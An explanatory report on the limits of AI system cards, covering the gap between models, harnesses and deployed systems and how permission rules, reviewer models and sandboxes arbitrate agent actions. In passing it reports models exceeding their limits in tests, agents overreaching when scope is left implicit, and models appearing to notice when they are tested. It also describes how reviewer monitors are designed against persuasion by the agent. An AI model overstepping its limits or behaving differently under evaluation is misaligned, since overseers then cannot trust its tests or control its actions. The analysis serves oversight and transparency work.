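# Limits of AI system cards and what disclosing a system's architecture could add

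## What model cards and system cards are for

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a release to report the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. The format grew out of the model card, a much shorter document about a single trained model. Developers have never kept very closely to the division the two names suggest, with one document for the model and another for the whole product. This matters because users always interact with more than a model.

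### Model cards

In the 2010s companies often released trained models while saying little about where they worked and where they failed, and outsiders discovered the failures afterwards. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems had disproportionately high error rates for darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cited her case and proposed that every released model come with documentation, much as makers of electronic parts supply a datasheet with test figures.

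The card Mitchell and colleagues proposed runs to one or two pages and has nine sections: model details (who built it, when, which version, what type), intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They emphasized the quantitative analyses, and wanted results for each group of people separately and for combinations such as older men, because an average can hide a bad failure. One of their sample cards covered a network that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for anyone else. Another covered a classifier that scores comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and version 5 did better, which is a good reason to write a new card for each release.

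"Model Cards for Model Reporting" intended the cards for a wide range of readers, from engineers choosing between models to people harmed by a model's output, who might use the card to seek a remedy. The paper conceded that companies could leave out proprietary training techniques. It also acknowledged that a card would be only as accurate as its author was honest, so it recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

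Model cards became widely used. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

### From models to systems

A model card suits a product that consists of one model, but few large products do. Meta's ranking systems, for instance, combine several models with ordinary software and human review. In February 2022 the company published a pilot system card for the Instagram feed, which ranks unseen posts from accounts a person follows by how likely they are to interest that person. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the same image classifier might flag harmful content in one system and help recommend posts in another. A card for the classifier alone would not show how either system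 uses it.

*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes the format of a system card. The first page gives a short description of the system, its version and a diagram of its components. From there, readers can open the model card for each model or a summary of the parts that involve no machine learning. A step-by-step walkthrough then shows how the system handles an actual input, and readers may be able to change the input and see how the result changes.

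Meta's first system card described the system's architecture. OpenAI used the same name for a different kind of document. In April 2022, it began previewing DALL·E 2, which generates images from text, with a limited number of trusted users, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). In the opening lines of the accompanying card, preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, OpenAI promised initial findings on potential risks and on measures against them. According to OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), it had produced only two such cards by June of that year, one for DALL·E 2 and one for the language model GPT-4.

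The GPT-4 system card is part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A footnote defines "system" to include measures outside the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. More than 50 experts helped OpenAI look for risks, and the company compared an early version of the model with the one it launched. In the same report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware or training method. OpenAI uses "system" here largely to mean the protections around a model, whereas Meta had diagrammed a system's parts and the paths between them.

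*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, tries to distinguish model cards from system cards. It says a model card covers a model's performance and context, while a system card covers how an entire AI system, often several models working together, performs a specific task. A system card can also trace how the system turns an actual input into a ranking or prediction. The agency cites Meta for this description. To show why the distinction matters, it notes that Google had published a model card for its language model PaLM 2 but no document of any kind for Bard, the chat service that ran on it.

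NTIA was also unhappy with how much the cards varied. Meta listed the sources of LLaMA's training data with percentages, but described LLaMA 2's only in a general phrase. A reader comparing documents like these cannot tell whether a missing detail reflects an executive's decision or a real difference between the systems. The labels are still used inconsistently. The newsletter tairc, in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, contrasts two uses of "system card". OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes a product with a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Anthropic uses the term for reports on a model's capabilities, its safety evaluations and the decision to deploy it.

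### Model, harness and deployed system

Take an assistant that reads a person's email and books their travel. The user asks it for a train to Thursday's meeting.

The *model* is the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input into an output. Here, both are text. The model can output a line in an agreed format that requests a mail search for "Thursday meeting", but it cannot open a mailbox or pay for anything itself.

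The *harness* is the software around the model. It combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into an input, which it sends to the model. If the output contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the next input and calls the model again. This loop continues through the mail search and the timetable until the model outputs a request to buy a ticket for £64. Depending on its design and settings, the harness might then buy the ticket, stop and ask the user, or refuse because purchases are capped at £50.

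The *deployed system* is everything the user interacts with. Besides the model and the harness, it includes safeguards (such as a filter that scans incoming mail for instructions planted by a stranger), a stored note that the user likes aisle seats, and any settings the user or an employer has chosen. If the employer raises the spending cap on Friday, the assistant buys a ticket that it would have refused to buy on Thursday. The model's weights haven't changed, so the model card needs no revision.

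OpenAI made a change of roughly this kind to DALL·E 2 in 2022. When a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender ("firefighter", for example), OpenAI applied a technique "at the system level" to make the results more varied. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The word "harness" is now common in the industry. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also updated what it calls the Codex harness, the software around its coding agent. It credited the two together with making computer-use tasks 1.9 times faster, so the figure doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the harness.

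Even a full card for the travel assistant would not explain to the user why the assistant picked the 7:15 over the 8:02 on a particular morning. Procope and colleagues borrow a distinction between global explanations, which cover how an overall system works, and local ones, which cover a particular prediction. Meta offers both. When the company announced 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram in June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that it also planned to expand "Why am I seeing this?", a feature that shows users why a given item appeared in their feed. System cards are global explanations, as any account of a system's architecture would be, so someone with a complaint about one booking needs the record of that booking.

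### Publishers and readers in late 2026

Leading developers now routinely publish a card when they launch a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations; paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI also wrote a short safety overview for general readers, with a numbered list of findings and a link to the full card.

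OpenAI kept changing the full card after the launch. On September 22 it corrected its results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The same day it added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It logs these changes by date, which helps because a customer who read the card at launch and a regulator who reads it a month later may see different numbers.

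OpenAI also writes cards for image products, such as the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Anthropic keeps a public index of its cards by release, as tairc notes. Meta's 22 cards are of the older kind, which describe recommendation systems. Meta wrote them for both experts and non-experts and published them in 22 languages.

Readers want different things from these cards. A company deciding whether to give the travel assistant access to its staff's mailboxes needs to know what the assistant will do with a malicious email. Researchers need test conditions described exactly enough to repeat the tests. Regulators need claims they can check. Procope and colleagues expected ordinary users to care more about which of their information a system uses, why, and how to opt out.

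One document probably cannot do all of that. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence on their use, and concluded that no single form serves every group equally well. Dense technical reports of more than 50 pages help AI researchers but may shut out almost everybody else. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, noted that many cards were on code-sharing sites that policymakers seldom visit, in formats that people outside machine learning can find hard to follow. They added that outsiders often have trouble verifying what a card contains, partly because they cannot access the version of the model that the developer tested.

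Cards may also help the people who write them, even if nobody outside the company reads them. Instagram's team introduced model cards mainly as a set of checks to get engineers to think about unintended consequences before a launch. OpenAI told NTIA that preparing its system cards helps shape its internal practices.

### The argument for describing the architecture

An *architectural disclosure* would state what parts a deployed system has, how they connect, which part has final control, and what information persists between uses. For the travel assistant, it would cover the spending cap, when the harness pauses for confirmation, and the stored note about aisle seats. The argument that developers should publish one depends on four premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

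1. *Behaviour depends on parts outside the model.* The spending cap is an invented case and the DALL·E 2 change a real one. But the model may count for far more than its surroundings: OpenAI tested whether models overstep their limits when a task is hard or impossible, and GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases while GPT-6 Astra never did.

2. *Current cards describe those parts thinly.* If a card gives ten pages to the model's test scores and a sentence to the rules for purchases, a buyer of the travel assistant learns little about purchases. Against this, some cards do go through the surrounding parts one by one, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) does with ChatGPT's refusals, the classifiers on prompts and images, the blocklists and the automatic rewriting of what users type.

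3. *A description would let outsiders learn something that tests do not show.* Someone who tries the assistant only on cheap tickets will never run into the cap, whereas one line of documentation would reveal it. Yet experiment can uncover a good deal of hidden machinery, and a report listed in the AI Incident Database tells of researchers who noticed, just by using DALL·E 2, that it seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to their prompts.

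4. *The gain is worth the cost.* Somebody has to write the description and revise it whenever a part changes, and Meta warned in its first pilot that too much detail could help an attacker to reverse-engineer a system. The gain itself is uncertain, because Winecoff and Bogen found that the people who write AI documentation often lack the incentives and resources to do it well, so a company could bear the expense and still produce something that informs nobody.

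## What current system cards disclose and what they leave out

Developers' current system cards cover test results and safeguards at length but give little space to the other parts of the system around the model. Page limits don't explain this, since Google documented its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026 with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, according to the AI commentator thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

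### One checklist for three developers

A company about to give the travel assistant access to its staff's mailboxes would want to know seven things:

- *Base model*: which trained network does the work, and what sort of network is it?
- *Routing*: does the system ever pass a request to a different model?
- *Tools*: what can it operate?
- *Order of permission checks*: if a user approves a £64 ticket, does the £50 cap still block it?
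- *Memory*: what does the system keep, and for how long?
- *Safeguards*: what screens the inputs, outputs and actions?
- *Change log*: what has the developer altered since launch?

The table applies this list to the opening parts of recent cards (contents lists, change logs, summaries and first chapters), together with launch announcements and published commentary. "Absent" means the item does not appear in that material, though it may appear later in the card, since these documents are long.

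| Item | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Named only, with training in outline | Named only | Named only, with training hardware and software |
| Routing | Absent | Described: an older model answers blocked requests | Absent |
| Tools | Named only: Codex, chat plugins | Named only: Claude Code, computer use | Absent |
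| Order of permission checks | Absent | Named only: one check on coding agents' actions | Absent |
| Memory | Named only: safety signals carried across conversations | Named only: a bar on editing earlier context | Absent |
| Safeguards | Described | Described | Described |
| Change log | Described, with dated entries | Described for Fable 5; none in the first edition for Opus 5.5 | Named only: one date per card |

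System cards name the base model but disclose little else about it. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs, one of which is about how to read the comparison scores. According to thezvi, Google's model card for Argon mentions the usual kinds of data, Google's own chips and its training software. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed for Claude Fable 5, an earlier release in the same line as Fable 5.2.

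"Architecture" in that list means the internal design of the network, which a buyer of the travel assistant probably doesn't need to know. Developers tend to use the word this way. For example, Google DeepMind's (2026) card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model that helps robots reason about space, has an "Architecture" field. It names the parent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and refers readers to that model's card. Even a complete entry in such a field would leave out the travel assistant's spending cap.

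Anthropic has been the most open of the three about routing. Classifiers, models that sort requests into permitted and forbidden kinds, screen requests to Fable 5.2. When they block a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Opus 4.8 also handles most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5.

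OpenAI has given a fuller account of routing in the past. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that picks a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as users switching models manually. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller models take over. The card's description of this mechanism is decent and fits in one paragraph.

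None of the three sets out the order of permission checks. Anthropic comes closest. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, alongside Opus 5.5, the company introduced a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. A buyer who knows the classifier exists still doesn't know whether it runs before or after the user's own permission settings are applied, or whether a user can overrule it.

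System cards mostly mention memory in passing. In a passage about conversations on self-harm and violence, OpenAI mentions "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This safeguard has to keep or retrieve information from earlier conversations, which can change how the system treats a user later. The passage gives the safeguard's purpose but not how long the signals last or whether a user can see them. The Next Web (2026), covering the launch, reported a second memory feature that lets OpenAI's coding agent Codex keep searchable notes between context windows (the stretches of text a model can take in at one time).

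Developers disclose more about safeguards than about the rest of the system. OpenAI lists encryption of Astra's saved weights, monitoring of every internal run in which the model uses tools, and staff who receive an alert and can stop the work. It has extended a similar monitor to customers' tool-using work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on mitigations, with sections on training, safeguards that operate while the model runs, monitoring after launch, control of the AI itself, and access for trusted users. That chapter takes up about five of the report's 217 pages, and about eight pages in a later chapter cover tests of the safeguards against misuse.

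### What the cards do well

OpenAI keeps a good change log for the Astra card. It has six entries for September 2026 alone, and they cover more than typos. On September 9, for instance, OpenAI removed a chart it thought was confusing and added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Anthropic's logs can record even smaller changes. In February 2026 the company revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, lowering one score from 70.7% to 70.6% and replacing "model card" with "system card" on page 13, so even Anthropic mixes up the two names. The same log records a correction to a restated promise, from "all future models" to "all future frontier models" above a certain capability, to match the wording of the original commitment.

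OpenAI also ran some tests on more than the model alone. It scored Astra's behaviour with users under 18 while the protections for teenagers were on, and ran its high-risk conversations with safety context as well. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to the card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI built dots from existing model and agent capabilities, so an update limited to new models would not have needed to cover them. The appendix extended the card from a model to a product built on that model. A buyer of such a product would want to know where an agent's state is stored. This might be a minor detail for a chatbot, but an always-on agent has to store an instruction it receives on Monday if it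 is to act on it on Thursday.

### The AI Agent Index

Three developers are a small sample, and all three have large safety teams. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample, of products rather than models. It narrowed 95 candidates to 30 that could carry out most of a task independently, had a large public or commercial presence, and worked for general purposes with little set-up. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five were agents that operate a browser or computer, and thirteen were platforms for automating business workflows.

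The team tried to fill in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all. Seven authors each annotated a category of fields instead of a set of products, which kept the standard for memory, for example, the same across all 30 products. At least one other author reviewed every entry. They used only public material such as documentation, websites, demos and papers, and ran no experiments. They recorded features of the agent but not of the underlying model. Developers then had four weeks to correct the entries. Just under a quarter responded in some form, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

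The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or about 17%. Of the 240 fields related to safety, 135 had no public information, or 56%. If those blanks are all among the 227, as they appear to be, safety accounts for well over half of the missing information but less than a fifth of the fields. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all of the 30 run on models from just three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so much of what distinguishes the products must lie in the harness, the tools and the settings. For most of these products, the public can read safety tests of the underlying model but not of the product itself.

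The results on architecture and memory are better, which somewhat weakens the argument for new disclosures. Staufer and colleagues put both under technical capabilities, along with models and tools, and put approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops under autonomy and control. Blanks were most common in the categories for safety and for how an agent interacts with other websites and systems. Developers evidently do publish something about how their agents work, often in help pages and product documentation where a reader of system cards wouldn't think to look.

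A filled field in the index averages 14 words. That's enough to record that an agent remembers a user's preferences, but hardly enough to add where it keeps them, when it deletes them and who else can write to the store. The annotators were summarizing, so the original documentation may go into more detail.

In the index, "None found" means that the annotators found no public information about a feature. They used a separate label for features they confirmed were absent. The index's cut-off date was December 31, 2025, which is earlier than every card in the table above, so its percentages don't describe the market in late 2026.

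### The wrong object

The cards have three kinds of gaps, each with a different remedy. One arises when a developer documents the model but the customer uses a system.

OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks and its jailbreak tests on Astra without system-level safeguards. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and OpenAI acknowledged that its jailbreak tests measure only one layer of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports how the model behaved as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and in computer use, also without the extra safeguards that apply in production. There, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

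It makes sense to test a model without the product's filters, because filters can fail and leave only the model's own behaviour as a safeguard. OpenAI gives roughly this reason, saying it wants the underlying behaviour to meet its safety bar. For deliberate misuse, such a test also errs on the cautious side, because the real product has further defences.

But this caution doesn't apply to every kind of failure. Suppose the travel assistant's harness shortens a long conversation and drops the instruction "nothing before 8 a.m.", and the assistant then books a 7:15 a.m. departure. A benchmark of the model alone would miss this error, because the model did as well as it could with the text it received, and so would make the product look *safer* than it is.

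Anthropic's paired releases illustrate the problem. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, accurately calls them "two configurations" of one model. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. But when someone asks Fable 5.2 to write a working exploit, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the Mythos score doesn't predict the quality of the response.

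A biologist may also care how often the safeguards block legitimate work. Help Net Security reported that early testing produced about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. That drop is welcome, but a biologist can't tell from a relative figure how many of their requests will be blocked.

Settings can raise a system's performance as well as restrict it. OpenAI sells a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it beats the standard one on a benchmark of legal assignments. In a biology trial that Anthropic ran for Mythos 5.2, by contrast, teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to particular product surfaces and tools (quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). If the software held the teams back, the trial understated what the same model could do in a better harness, which should worry anyone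 who uses such a trial to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's dated index, listed dozens of documents in late November 2026, covering language models, image and music generators, robots and open models. It had no entries for the Gemini app, AI Mode or Antigravity, although Argon runs in all three. NTIA made the same complaint in 2024 about the lack of a document for Bard.

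### The wrong moment

A system card can become outdated within days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on June 9, 2026, described a new safeguard that made Claude less effective at helping people build frontier language models. According to a passage copied by a commenter on Hacker News, this safeguard would not be visible to the user, unlike Anthropic's interventions for biology or cybersecurity. By June 11, Anthropic had changed the safeguard so that Fable would hand such requests to an Opus model, as it did with other blocked requests. Anthropic also rewrote several parts of the card to match, including a discussion of the model's welfare that had raised concerns about the earlier version.

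Anthropic changed the safeguards but reported no new version of the model. A researcher who encountered the original safeguards might have blamed a poor answer on the model's ability, while from June 11 the same researcher would have received an answer from a different model. Anthropic deserves credit for logging the change, because few outsiders could have reconstructed it otherwise. But a change log only records edits to the card, so if a developer alters a harness and nobody edits the card, the alteration won't appear in the log.

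Models also change after launch. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and may therefore differ from the figures published at launch. Anyone who chose GPT-5.6 Sol based on its launch card may therefore be using a slightly different model. In the extreme case of the GPT-5 router, OpenAI retrained it continuously, so any description of its behavior immediately started going out of date.

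Some cards are published only after the product is released. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promises to governments that it would publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson told the magazine on April 2 that a card was "forthcoming", but there was still none a week later. Google has since published one, and Google's index of model cards lists its latest update as June 27, 2025. The index gives only one date for each card and doesn't describe the changes, so readers can use it to tell whether a card is newer than their copy, but not how it differs.

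Google often refers readers from one card to another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* directs readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the newer model's known limitations and acceptable uses. This avoids repetition, but it also means that an edit to the older card can change what is disclosed about the newer model even if the newer card stays the same.

### Missing evidence

In other places, the developer documents the right thing at the right time, but a reader still can't judge the claim. In a review of the Argon safety report, thezvi complained that there was no way to tell what some scores meant. He also accused Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always came out ahead, most obviously on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the model card, Google summed up its adversarial testing by stating that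 results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but a reader who doesn't know the thresholds learns only that Google decided to launch.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is an attempt to measure such omissions. Its staff ask every developer the same questions, award or withhold a point for each, and publish the scoring rule with an example of an answer that would earn the point. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, records a zero for Google on the question about the five largest sources of data from the company's own products used to build the model. To earn another point, a developer has to name its web crawler and explain how website owners can opt out.

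This method has an advantage over a general complaint about secrecy, because a developer can see exactly which sentence would have earned the point. However, questions about training data and crawlers concern how the model was made. A company could answer them all without telling the buyer of the travel assistant who can override the cap. The AI Agent Index is a better starting point for that, because it has fields for approvals, memory and emergency stops.

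Evidence from outside evaluators should help, and system cards now include a fair amount of it, though on very uneven terms. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, contributed a section to the Opus 5.5 card and published it separately (METR, 2026) with an unusually frank note about its independence. Anthropic didn't pay for the work. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to test whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not assess the model's alignment or set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds.

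Readers need those few sentences to judge how much weight to give the results, and every outside test should come with similar details. Without them, readers can't tell what "METR tested the model" means. For Mythos 5.2, according to thezvi, METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The mismatch probably made the test more conservative, but readers can conclude that only if they know about it. Google's 217-page report has a section on independent testing under each of three misuse risks (biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation). Its contents list shows that each section is about a page long, which leaves little room to describe the conditions under which the testers worked.

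Even complete evidence has a further weakness, because models increasingly appear to notice when they are being tested. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Publishing more results from the same tests won't fix this. It is one of the better reasons to want a description of the system's architecture as well, since if the harness enforces the £50 cap, the cap holds whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

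### Whether cards were ever meant to do this

A defender of current practice could answer that these criticisms fault system cards for omitting technical detail that developers never promised. The anonymous blog 4o4-ai, in a piece on the GPT-5.5 card, calls system cards "disclosure documents rather than technical papers". Developers describe their aims in similar terms. OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 card as a detailed report of what it did to understand and reduce safety risks before deployment, and Google DeepMind calls its model cards "simple, structured overviews".

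It is reasonable for a system card to leave out some detail. A card that documented every component would be longer than the Argon report, which is already too long for almost anyone outside the field. Much of the missing detail, such as which database stores a note that a customer prefers aisle seats, is also of no use to the public.

The purpose of system cards only partly excuses them from describing architecture, in part because developers have claimed broader uses for them. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind hoped the information would give developers deeper insights and help them build more robust products on top of the model, which is a modest engineering purpose. Meta's original system card also consisted largely of a diagram of components and a walkthrough, so the format has included this kind of information before.

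The stronger objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic both rely partly on components outside the model to conclude that their products are safe enough. OpenAI reports jailbreak results for the bare model, then says that production safeguards make harmful assistance much harder to obtain. Anthropic judges that it can deploy Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already uses for Fable 5. A company can reasonably decline to explain its database, but when the safety case depends on a component, readers need to know what it does, when it acts and what can override it. Otherwise, they have to take that part of the case on trust.

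The cards fall short of this standard in particular places, and some of the omissions look easy to fix. Describing the order of permission checks in the travel assistant might take a paragraph. Describing Anthropic's rule for blocked cybersecurity requests takes less, since a trade publication explained in one sentence which model answers them.

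## How a deployed system decides which action to take

*Action arbitration* is the process that determines which possible or proposed actions a system carries out and what can veto them. It is needed when parts of the system conflict. For example, a user may approve a payment that exceeds a spending cap, or a model may propose an email that a filter rejects. A list of the system's parts doesn't show which one prevails. In current agents, ordinary software does most of the arbitration, and a second model or a person handles cases that fixed rules leave open.

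### Origins in robotics and neuroscience

Roboticists worked on this problem decades before language models could take actions such as sending email. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks of MIT split a robot's control program into layers that ran at the same time. The bottom layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it to explore distant places. A higher layer could replace the signals entering a lower one or block the signals leaving it. No central program chose between the layers, so an engineer had to trace the connections to find out whether exploring would override wandering.

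Animals face the same conflict, since a rat that is both hungry and frightened can't feed and flee at the same time. Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed in *The Basal Ganglia: A Vertebrate Solution to the Selection Problem?* (1999) that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, work as a central switch. The switch receives a signal of each candidate behaviour's urgency, holds every behaviour back by default and releases the most urgent one. Part of their argument was that a central switch needs fewer connections. If each of 20 behaviours had to inhibit all the others directly, the brain would need 20 × 19 = 380 connections, whereas a central switch needs one in and one out for each behaviour, or 40.

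Like the switch, many software agents hold an action back until something releases it. But any competition between alternatives has mostly happened by then, inside the language model. The model tends to propose one action, or a small batch, and the checks around it allow the action, block it or refer it to a person.

### Reasoning, planning and permission

A model may weigh several actions and drop all but one before it requests anything. That reasoning shapes the proposal, but the rest of the system begins arbitrating when the proposal reaches the harness. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, traced this division between model and harness in the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, where the model can only request tools, as in the travel assistant. They conclude that even a manipulated model can't override the harness's checks, because those run in separate code.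 Their conclusion is convincing for a fixed rule but less so when the check is another model, which can also misjudge an action.

An instruction affects a system's actions only through the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt shape only what Claude tries to do. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model failed to respect a warning prohibiting an action in 17.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, so a buyer shouldn't rely on a warning alone to prevent an action. In a separate evaluation with auto-review, where a second model can block an action, Astra completed none of the prohibited actions. Because the evaluations differed, the gap between their results doesn't measure the reviewer's effect.

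Some products build planning into the harness, so that the agent sets out several steps before taking any of them. Devin, another coding agent, keeps explicit plans and task lists, according to Liu and colleagues, whereas Claude Code mostly runs a simple loop in which the model picks its next step after seeing the result of the last one. Claude Code also has a plan mode that waits for the user to approve a plan before starting work. Users seem to take this decision more seriously than individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Approving a plan still can't replace later checks, because a plan to "send the outstanding invoices" may not include the address each invoice will go to.

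### An invoice on its way to a client

Suppose the owner of a small design studio tells an AI assistant to send Harbour Books its October invoice for £1,850. Every kind of check described below exists in at least one current product.

The harness begins by assembling text from sources of unequal authority. The studio's standing instructions are to copy the accountant on every invoice, the owner has just typed a request, and a recent email from the client contains a new billing address. Developers train models to rank such sources. Liu and colleagues describe Anthropic's order as Anthropic first, then the business that deploys the model, then the user. The model should treat the client's email as information, not as a command. Because the model learns this ranking in training, the harness can label the sources but can't guarantee that the model will act according to the labels.

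Models handle the ranking better when someone states it. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, dots, on tasks where the permissions changed partway through, and the agents adapted correctly in all 17 cases where the change was explicit. In another test, the scope often changed from task to task without the user saying so, and the agents had to infer it from business records and common sense. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but it flagged moderate overreach in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. If the studio's owner wants the accountant copied on every invoice, writing that down is safer than relying on the assistant to infer it from habit.

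Claude Code next assembles the list of tools, leaving out any that the user or employer has banned outright, so the model never sees them. Liu and colleagues count up to 54 built-in tools, 35 of which depend on feature flags or the type of user. If the studio has banned the email tool, the assistant can draft the invoice but can't propose to send it. The log will show no refusal because the assistant made no request, and the owner may conclude that the model isn't very capable.

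With the tool available, the model proposes an action, such as sending a specific file and message to a specific address. The harness then checks the action against fixed rules, in an order given in Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code's machinery. It checks the deny rules first, and a match blocks the tool. If none matches, the harness applies the current permission mode, a setting that determines how freely the agent may act, and then the allow rules. If the action is still undecided, the harness calls a function that the developer supplies. Because deny rules come first, a rule against emailing anyone outside the client list overrides a rule that allows invoices to Harbour Books, even though the second rule is more specific. In the mode that bypasses permissions, any action that no deny rule blocks goes ahead without the harness checking the allow rules.

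If the rules don't settle the matter, a reviewing model may. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a feature for this called auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is itself a Codex agent with one narrow job. It reads a shortened transcript, relevant tool results and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewer is a separate agent because the main one is under pressure to finish the task and may come to see the approval step as an obstacle.

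Anthropic gives its reviewer less to read. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but neither the agent's own prose nor the results of its tools. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. It also has a cost. For the invoice, the reviewer would see the owner's request and the outgoing email, but not the client record from which the assistant took the address, so it couldn't tell a real address from a made-up one. Anthropic knows about this weakness and accepts it. (In its own tests, adding the missing material made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.)

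The *confirmation policy* says when the agent must stop and get a person's approval. A sensible policy for the studio might require a click for any invoice over £1,000. But a click is weaker evidence of consent than it seems. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests blocked only about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the studio's owner, who would probably check a bill to a real client more carefully. Even so, requiring approval for every action may protect the studio less than requiring it twice a day.

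An approved action may still run inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change and which networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it has to ask first. If the sandbox blocks access to the mail server, the agent can't email the invoice, even if the approval policy lets it send email without asking. However, the sandbox can't undo an email that has already been sent.

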